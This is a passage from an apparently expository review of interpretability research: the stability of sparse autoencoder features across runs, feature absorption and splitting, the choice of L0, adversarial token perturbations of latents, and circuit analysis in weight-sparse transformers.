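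The L1 penalty may not be the cause of that. The amounts of each feature came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU latent can't be negative. An SAE limited to positive amounts needs two opposite latents for each feature, or 32 in all. The TopK rule that Song and colleagues define for their proofs keeps the largest scores of either sign. If they used the same rule in the experiment, only the L1 version had too few latents.

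The artificial data of Nelson and colleagues included negative amounts. Ordinary TopK SAEs, which allow only positive amounts, had an average similarity of 0.61 between runs, and allowing negative amounts raised it to 0.94. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the same change raised similarity only from 0.81 to 0.87.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test without this problem. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, all with positive amounts and an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 features, though it still explained about 67% of the variance.

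TopK found the features, so they were there to find, and the other three failed because they searched poorly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because a hard limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found BatchTopK practically identical to TopK in both stability and reconstruction. Whatever separates the two so sharply on the artificial data doesn't seem to matter much there, so I wouldn't conclude that BatchTopK is useless on real networks.

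### Too many latents, or too few

In these tests the number of latents matched the number of features. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the size of a real dictionary is a guess. Song and colleagues, whose test with twice as many latents as features appeared in the first section, also tried having too few. Eight features were active at a time in both tests:

| | True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
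|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, an SAE learns several near-copies of the same feature. When Song and colleagues ranked the latents by their similarity to the true features, the similarity stayed high well beyond the 80th latent. Each run learns its own set of near-copies, and small differences determine which of them are matched between runs, so this inconsistency doesn't cast doubt on the features themselves.

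Garfinkle and Hillar's theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. When more than one feature is active at a time, it covers at least one fewer feature for each spare latent, so it covers none once the dictionary is twice as large as it should be. The SAEs in the first row of the table had dictionaries of exactly that size and still recovered the features well, so the guarantee is quite pessimistic.

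A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with too few latents has to leave features out or blend them. Suppose the data contain 800 features, all equally common and equally strong, and the SAE has only 80 latents. Many different sets of 80 features would then fit the data about equally well. Repeated runs find different features because there is no unique best dictionary of that size, even though the features themselves are definite.

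The score of 0.75 in the second row also overstates the recovery. A follow-up experiment with the same numbers of features and latents produced almost the same scores, 0.74 and 0.62. Its activations had 20 dimensions, where even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.67 to the nearest of 800 others.

### Rare features

Real features are not equally common. To imitate this, Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test with features that appeared in anywhere from one in 16 activations to about one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43%, while recovery by the other three types rose from almost none to between 7% and 9%. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance and recovered almost only the most common features.

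Their distribution shows why the loss is so insensitive to the rest. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that found that 43% and missed the other 1,800 or so would therefore have only a slightly higher loss, and learning one more rare feature would hardly change it.

Song and colleagues measured how SAEs divide their latents between common and rare features. They sorted 800 features into ten groups of 80, made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew faster than its frequency, roughly as frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two.

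One SAE can therefore have enough latents for common concepts, or even too many, but far too few for rare ones. This fits the finding that in real networks, frequently active latents agree best between runs. The theorem requires only that features appear in enough different combinations, so rare features can in principle be just as identifiable as common ones, but in practice they appear in few combinations and finding them barely reduces the loss.

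### Concepts with more than one dimension

The explanation so far assumes that a feature is a single direction. Suppose instead that a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at 0 degrees, 6 am at 90 and noon at 180, and that all hours are equally common. An SAE has three latents for this circle and can use two at a time, with positive activations.

A sparse autoencoder could place three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle representing time of day. Every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring latents, so a mixture of those two reconstructs it exactly. A reader would describe these latents as "around midnight", "around 8 am" and "around 4 pm". Latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees would work equally well, but their descriptions would be "around 4 am", "around noon" and "around 8 pm". The second set is the first rotated by 60 degrees, and the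 data look the same after that rotation, so both sets have the same reconstruction error, number of active latents and average L1 penalty.

The nearest latents in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Neither set is wrong, and no amount of extra data would favour either. The theorem doesn't apply because the three directions fail the spark condition for two active latents. They lie in a plane, so each is a mixture of the other two.

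PW-MCC takes the absolute value of similarity, so it ignores signs. Noon is exactly opposite midnight, which gives them a similarity of −1, and PW-MCC treats that as a perfect match. It would score the two dictionaries as identical even though their latents are most active at opposite times of day. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign, so their measure would register the difference.

A few more latents would also hide the problem. With four evenly spaced latents, no direction in the plane is more than 45 degrees from the nearest one, which just passes the cutoff. Covering every direction this closely in ten dimensions would take more than a hundred latents. A concept that needs many dimensions is therefore much more likely to produce unmatched latents than one that forms a circle.

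Real networks show some signs of this. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the unstable latents of GPT-2 SAEs spread over, and did the same for equally large groups of stable latents. The unstable latents covered the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620. The dimensions that best summarised one run's unstable latents summarised those of other runs almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

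So the unstable latents occupy much the same region in every run, although their individual directions differ. But this region has 450 dimensions, far more than the two needed for a circle, and the evidence doesn't show that it consists of multidimensional concepts. The unstable latents are also rarer than the stable ones, so some may come from rare features that each run learned imperfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

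An experiment on artificial data tested whether features that share a region could cause instability. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they covered was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

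This shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable. But one quarter is lower than I'd expect if each run chose its own directions within the plane, because twenty latents spread around a plane would nearly always have a neighbour within 45 degrees. Either the latents bunched together in a few places or they pointed partly out of the plane.

In *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) take the geometric argument further. They argue, according to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, that a multidimensional concept can have several valid sets of latents, so researchers should expect training runs with different seeds to divide it differently.

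### Is there an answer to find?

If repeated trainings find different features because the search fails, rather than because no single answer exists, a better search should bring the runs closer together. Nelson and colleagues tested this by giving the encoder five steps instead of one. On artificial data with unrelated features, the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001, and the similarity between dictionaries rose from 0.93 to 0.999. A single answer therefore existed for this data, and the better encoder found it in every run.

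On Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the similarity between dictionaries fell from 0.86 to 0.80 and the overlap between active latents fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining barrier is optimisation, because the encoder is now flexible enough but training doesn't reach the best solution. Another possible explanation is that many dictionaries reconstruct real activations about equally well, so a more flexible encoder could fit the data better without making the dictionaries from different runs more similar. Their experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

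Longer training doesn't settle the question either. The share of unstable latents on GPT-2 levelled off at about 8%. This would be expected if those latents had no unique counterpart, but also if they were stuck in local optima, because more training doesn't help an SAE that no small change can improve.

The example of 20 features in a plane shows that the true features can be recoverable from the data even when the SAE's objective doesn't favour them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which only one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of the stable latents. The remainders clustered around the true features, and replacing the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those features. When they then froze the corrected vectors and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve, so training an SAE only to reconstruct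 would not have favoured these features, however good the search. This way of correcting the vectors relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, so it wouldn't work directly on a real network.

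## What changes with the settings, the training data and the input

Some disagreement is natural between SAEs that differ in size, sparsity or training text. It is a problem when it shows that a latent's description was never quite accurate.

### Larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm, since the three latents are as easy to understand as the original.

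If larger dictionaries only split latents, each would be a more detailed version of the one before, and a large enough dictionary might list every feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit is a combination of smaller ones.

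To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction then includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding these latents usually did improve the reconstruction.

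Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Only about 6% were novel between SAEs of the same size, so variation between runs explains little of this. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, which is about half the gap between the two SAEs. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE has no similar latent, and its error is 22% higher when that latent is active in the larger SAE. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features altogether, and Leask and colleagues found novel latents at every increase in size they examined, up to 12,288 latents.

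Large dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as separate directions. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents can do it with only one active, if each stands for a combination such as "blue square". An SAE's sparsity rule favours the nine, even though they contain no more information than the six.

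Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a first SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

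The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions could not be compressed nearly that well, so the latents do share parts. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The multiple-choice test would not detect this, because the wrong answers were random latents, and "scientist" is enough to rule out a latent about rugby. GPT-2 may also have its own direction for Einstein, close to its directions for scientists and Germany. A latent that matched this direction perfectly would decompose into the same parts.

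Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete rests on a direct measurement of reconstruction error, so it is stronger than their evidence that the latents are not atomic.

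Splitting can also happen when a dictionary has room to avoid it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". A single pair of latents could represent which name comes first, but the SAEs used ten or more, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. These latents were more similar across seeds and training datasets than chance would predict, so random variation in training is not the whole explanation. The paper adds that such a split might even be part of the best sparse description of the network, even if it looks odd to a person.

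### Latents with hidden exceptions

Suppose an SAE has a latent that seems to mean "starts with L". It is active on "lemon" and "ladder" but not on "lion". A separate latent for "lion" is active instead, and its decoder vector contains both the "lion" and "starts with L" directions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The lion example comes from a companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*.

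The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let "starts with L" and "lion" be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for "lion" is their sum. An SAE can move some or all of the "starts with L" direction into the decoder vector of the "lion" latent. If every decoder vector must have length 1, the latents then need these values on the word "lion":

| | "Starts with L" latent | "Lion" latent | L1 penalty |
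|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half absorbed | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Fully absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All three reconstruct "lion" perfectly, and none affects other words that start with L. The last has the lowest penalty, so training moves towards it. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the decoder vectors have no fixed length and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. In experiments, they also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty but where using fewer latents per word still helps.

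The argument depends on "lion" never appearing without "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped responding whenever that rarer feature was present.

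In the companion post, when the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent stayed on but became weaker whenever both were present. Quadrupling the L1 penalty switched the latent off in those cases. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder prevented absorption in these small experiments, but the reconstruction was no longer perfect once there were more features than dimensions.

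The same thing happens in real SAEs. One latent in a public Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and found that how strongly it favored the right answer depended heavily on the "short" latent. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. The network still represented the first letter of "short", but anyone relying on the main latent would have missed it.

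*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had more latents, but no choice of size or sparsity removed it. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn features that form hierarchies.

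Absorption is worse than ordinary splitting. If "starts with L" splits into capital L and small l, a reader can find both latents and see how they are related. After absorption, the general latent still looks like "starts with L" in almost every example, and inspecting it doesn't reveal the exceptions. A latent for deception that was inactive on a few specific kinds of deception would be an unreliable way to detect it.

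Comparing decoder vectors would not reveal the exceptions either. In the toy experiment, the general latent's decoder vector was exactly right, and only its encoder had changed. An SAE too small to have a "lion" latent cannot absorb the "starts with L" feature into it. A small and a large SAE could therefore have "starts with L" latents with identical decoder vectors, even though only the small SAE's latent fires on "lion".

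### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents per input, should equal the average number of features actually present, and that an SAE with any other L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off, since fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction.

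An example with two perpendicular features, A and B, each of length 1, shows why a low value causes trouble. Half of all inputs contain only A, and the other half contain both. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If its latents point at A and B, it reconstructs the first half perfectly and misses one feature on the second half, for an average squared error of 0.5. If the second latent instead points halfway between A and B, it reconstructs every input perfectly. Training to minimise reconstruction loss therefore favours a dictionary in which no latent represents B alone.

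Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five artificial features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five exactly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature. When they changed the data so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, those four latents came to include a negative amount of it. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature for the same reason.

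They also trained SAEs on 50 features with a correct L0 of 11:

- With L0 at 11, the SAE learned every feature.
- With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.
- With L0 at 5, every latent was wrong to some extent.

The last SAE had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary made of the true features, also limited to five active latents on average, had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot this SAE would look better than the correct dictionary.

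Changing L0 during training helps only when L0 is lowered. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 never fully learned them.

Having too few latents also produces mixtures. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when a single latent has to represent both a general feature and a more specific one, it learns a direction between the two. With the data in the A and B example, one latent pointing exactly at A leaves an average error of 0.5, while turning it about 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.19. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, this mixing comes from the reconstruction loss, so a heavier sparsity penalty doesn't fix it.

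Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the decoder vectors are least similar to each other on average, because latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. This method worked on the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, it led to the same L0 at which sparse probing worked best. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents.

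However, it is less clear whether there is one correct L0 for real networks. The main toy experiments have exactly as many latents as features, but a real dictionary may have more or fewer. A dictionary with a latent for "blue square" needs fewer active latents than one with separate latents for "blue" and "square", so the right L0 depends partly on the dictionary's size.

These results also make agreement between seeds harder to interpret, because every run could make the same mistake. The mixtures depend on which features occur together in the data, and that is the same for every seed. Several studies found that SAEs with fewer active latents agreed better between runs. That finding and the claim that a low L0 gives the wrong features can therefore both be true.

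### Different training text

Informal experiments with TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 suggest that the training text matters more than the seed. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, and a latent counted as matched if the other dictionary contained one similar enough:

| What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, web pages | 55% |
| Seed only, children's stories | 56% |
| Two broad mixtures of text (the Pile and RedPajama) | 29% |
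| Web pages and RedPajama | 24% |
| Web pages and children's stories | 15% |
| Children's stories and RedPajama | 6% |

The SAEs trained on different texts seem to have started from the same random weights. If anything, this would have made them more alike, so the effect of the training text may be larger than the table shows.

The lowest figures are not surprising, because an SAE trained only on children's stories has no examples from which to learn a latent for court citations. The low match between the Pile and RedPajama is more interesting because both are broad collections. One likely reason is that the same subjects appear in both but in different proportions. Song and colleagues found that SAEs give disproportionately many latents to common features, so a modest change in how often a subject appears can change how finely the dictionary divides it.

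The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed activations from each other's texts reasonably well. As with Monday's and Tuesday's weight in the lasso example, the explanations differed more than the predictions did. A dictionary therefore partly describes the text its makers chose to train it on, and someone looking for a rare behaviour needs to include examples of it in that text.

### One changed word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and replaced or added a single input token, chosen to disturb the latents as much as possible. They tested public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and recorded which latents were active at the end.

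Sometimes they wanted any change, and sometimes they wanted the latents to resemble those of a chosen, unrelated text. They usually achieved both aims across the whole set of active latents. On Gemma-2-9B, one token was enough to reduce the overlap with the original set to 20–30%, or to nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about a runner from 27% to 61%.

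They also tried to switch single latents on or off. This worked for more than 60% of the latents they selected, and for about 90% when switching a latent off. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the latents that were least active on the original text, many of which may never be active on any input.

These are worst cases, because the experimenters chose the most damaging token they could find. As a milder test, Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym. Only 66% to 73% of the active latents stayed the same, although the meaning hardly changed. But none of the individual latents they tracked, which were the most and least active ones, switched on or off. This suggests that synonyms mainly affect weakly active latents.

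It's less clear whether the network's own behaviour stayed the same. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to detect one broad property of each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. After the attacks, its miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. They checked the network's output only by reading its summaries of the original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed, but rarely mentioned the new token. These results support the claim that the broad subject survived, but they don't show that the output was unchanged.

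The fragility could come from the SAE or from the activations it receives. An SAE's sparsity rule can magnify small changes. If three latents have scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9 and only two can be active, a tiny change in the scores can swap the second and third. The overlap between the active latents before and after the change is then only one half. Such swaps could explain much of the effect of synonyms, but they don't explain the strongest attacks well, since in one example only two of the five most active latents remained among the top five.

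Those attacks may have changed the activations a great deal. One of them turned the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", inserting the name of a component used in iPhone apps. If the network then represented something about programming, an SAE that indicated programming would be right. The classifier can't rule this out, because it tracks only one property of the activation. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks' success varies with depth more because of the language model than because of the SAE, since small changes to the input can have disproportionate effects on the language model's activations.

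Separating the two explanations would require measuring how far each attack moves the activation itself. If the activation barely moves while most of the active latents change, the SAE is the fragile part. If the activation moves a long way, the change in latents may reflect a real change in the network.

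## Networks trained with few connections

An SAE adds its own errors and randomness to an explanation. Another approach is to train the network itself with so few connections that a person can follow them.

In an ordinary network, a neuron may take input from thousands of others, so a list of its inputs explains very little. If only nine of its input weights are nonzero, the list is short enough to read. A strict limit on connections should also make the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, as the first section explained, because the extra connections would have to be taken from elsewhere in the network. An ordinary network already has all the connections, so it doesn't face this tradeoff.

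Limiting the number of connections does not by itself prevent superposition, so Gao and colleagues gave their networks many more neurons as well as far fewer connections per neuron.

### Training, then pruning

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer carries a vector for each token through a series of layers, and each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The vector's entries are called channels. Some layers consist of neurons, which process each token separately, and others consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

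Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code as follows:

1. A standard optimiser updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each table of weights, the procedure keeps the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

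This is the TopK rule applied to weights instead of latents. A zeroed connection can return if a later update makes it larger than one of the remaining nonzero connections. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to an L0 penalty, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

Even a sparse network is too large to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues isolated the parts that carry out particular behaviours. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one task, the choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in another, on whether a loop is a "for" or "while" loop. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A circuit's nodes are neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the running vector. Its edges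 are the nonzero weights between them.

To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues gave each node an adjustable number. A node works normally if its number is positive and otherwise stays fixed at its average activation. Training adjusts the numbers to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. As with L0, the switch between on and off has no slope to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating updates. They usually required a task loss of 0.15, at which the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

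The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Counting edges somewhat favours sparse networks because they have fewer connections to begin with. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a network that keeps one weight in a hundred would have about one if its weights were placed at random. The count is a reasonable measure of the effort needed to understand a circuit, since a reader has to make sense of every edge, but it doesn't show that the sparse network uses fewer units.

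Making a network sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for block multiplication performs about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also has to calculate an update for every weight, even the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues think efficiency can be improved, but that scattered weights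 can never be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They have also not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The simplest circuit analysed has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

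The circuit relies on one attention head. In an attention head, the current token has a query, and every token it can look back to has a key and a value. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the query, key and value are single numbers:

1. An early layer calculates two numbers for each token. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
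2. A head in a later layer uses the "is it a quotation mark?" number as its key and the "which kind?" number as its value. The query is always about the same positive number, so the head pays most attention to the opening mark.
3. The output is therefore positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, and the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 5 and three other tokens get 0. The weights are proportional to $e^5 \approx 148$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the opening mark receives about 98% of the attention. The output is 0.98 if the mark's value is 1 and −0.98 if it is −1.

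Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all kinds of code. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. A constant therefore captures most of what the query does.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following those connections, without knowing the task in advance. That would be much harder for their other circuits, which have more such connections.

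### A circuit that counts brackets badly

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In the model, each opening bracket activates a detector. A head with a query close to zero then gives every token the same weight, so it outputs the detector's average over the text so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is above it.

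So the model measures how common opening brackets are rather than counting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the first row of the nested list continues to the 40th token, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict one bracket. Conversely, unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make it predict two.

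Gao and colleagues found both errors in the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is better evidence than a set of plausible labels, because the circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had been looking for. A pruned circuit could still reach the right answers by a different route from the full network, as other researchers have objected.

The published diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that Gao and colleagues judged redundant. They rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and they chose the three they analysed in detail because those looked simple.

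The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a later head finds that copy and retrieves the type stored there. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A weight that researchers find by studying one task may do something else outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters in any text, without choosing a task first.

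They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read them and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a function, they kept the weight at zero except where the function was true, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

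$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\text{loss with the weight restored where the function is true}-\text{original loss}}{\text{loss without the weight}-\text{original loss}}$$

They also restored the weight only where the function was false, which should repair very little. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it where its best function was true repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring it where that function was false repaired at most 25%, and the function was true for no more than half of all tokens. A function that was true for a random half of tokens would repair only about 50%.

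The test covered four models. Two came from the researcher Jacob Drori, who had trained a sparse and a dense model with the same design on the same simple English stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only nonzero weights, all from layers of neurons:

| | Same text used to write the function | New text | Reliable across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37% | 35% | 15% |
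| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

In Drori's pair of models, which provides the cleanest comparison, the sparse model had about six times as many interpretable weights on the strictest test. The scores of weights in the sparse models also depended little on the text used for testing, whereas on Pythia-70M about half of the variation in scores between weights was noise from the choice of text.

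The percentages are much less certain than the ranking of the models. They changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns above. The study's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the results on new text, 17% to 35%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they include the zeros, which make up about 99% of the weights.

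The functions can only refer to nearby tokens, and most just check whether the current token is on a short list. A weight that matters "when the text is about a person" would fail the test, so the test may underestimate how many weights are interpretable. On the other hand, the functions describe when a weight matters, not what it does. One weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Its best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string.

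Reading individual weights can also reveal more than reading neurons. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its inputs raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", which the model might otherwise confuse with them. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron would miss the inputs that lower its activation.

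### Sparse explanations of dense networks

Most people want to understand existing networks, nearly all of which are dense. Gao and colleagues tried to explain a small dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. At each layer, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the activations of a second network, so the connections between latents are sparse as well.

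If the bridges were trained only to translate activations, the two models could still process those activations differently. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions. There are too many possible hybrids to train them all, so they used only those with a single crossing.

They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. They also altered a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as "while", which should make the line end in a colon. The effect was as expected, but weaker. These two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model show that the channels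 correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models calculate it in the same way.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second network. They replace a table of weights $W$ with the product of two sparse tables, $W \approx AB$. This inserts a layer of new units into what used to be a single step. Each unit reads from the inputs with nonzero weights in its column of $A$ and writes to the outputs with nonzero weights in its row of $B$. A unit with three inputs and four outputs uses seven weights to reproduce a pattern that takes up twelve entries in $W$. The method looks for the two tables that minimise

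$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation entering the layer, and the total number of nonzero weights is fixed.

For one layer of GPT-2, this took a few thousand tokens of text, while the methods Yan and colleagues compared it with needed about a million to reach similar accuracy. The resulting circuits also had fewer edges on four tasks. The results were similar for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

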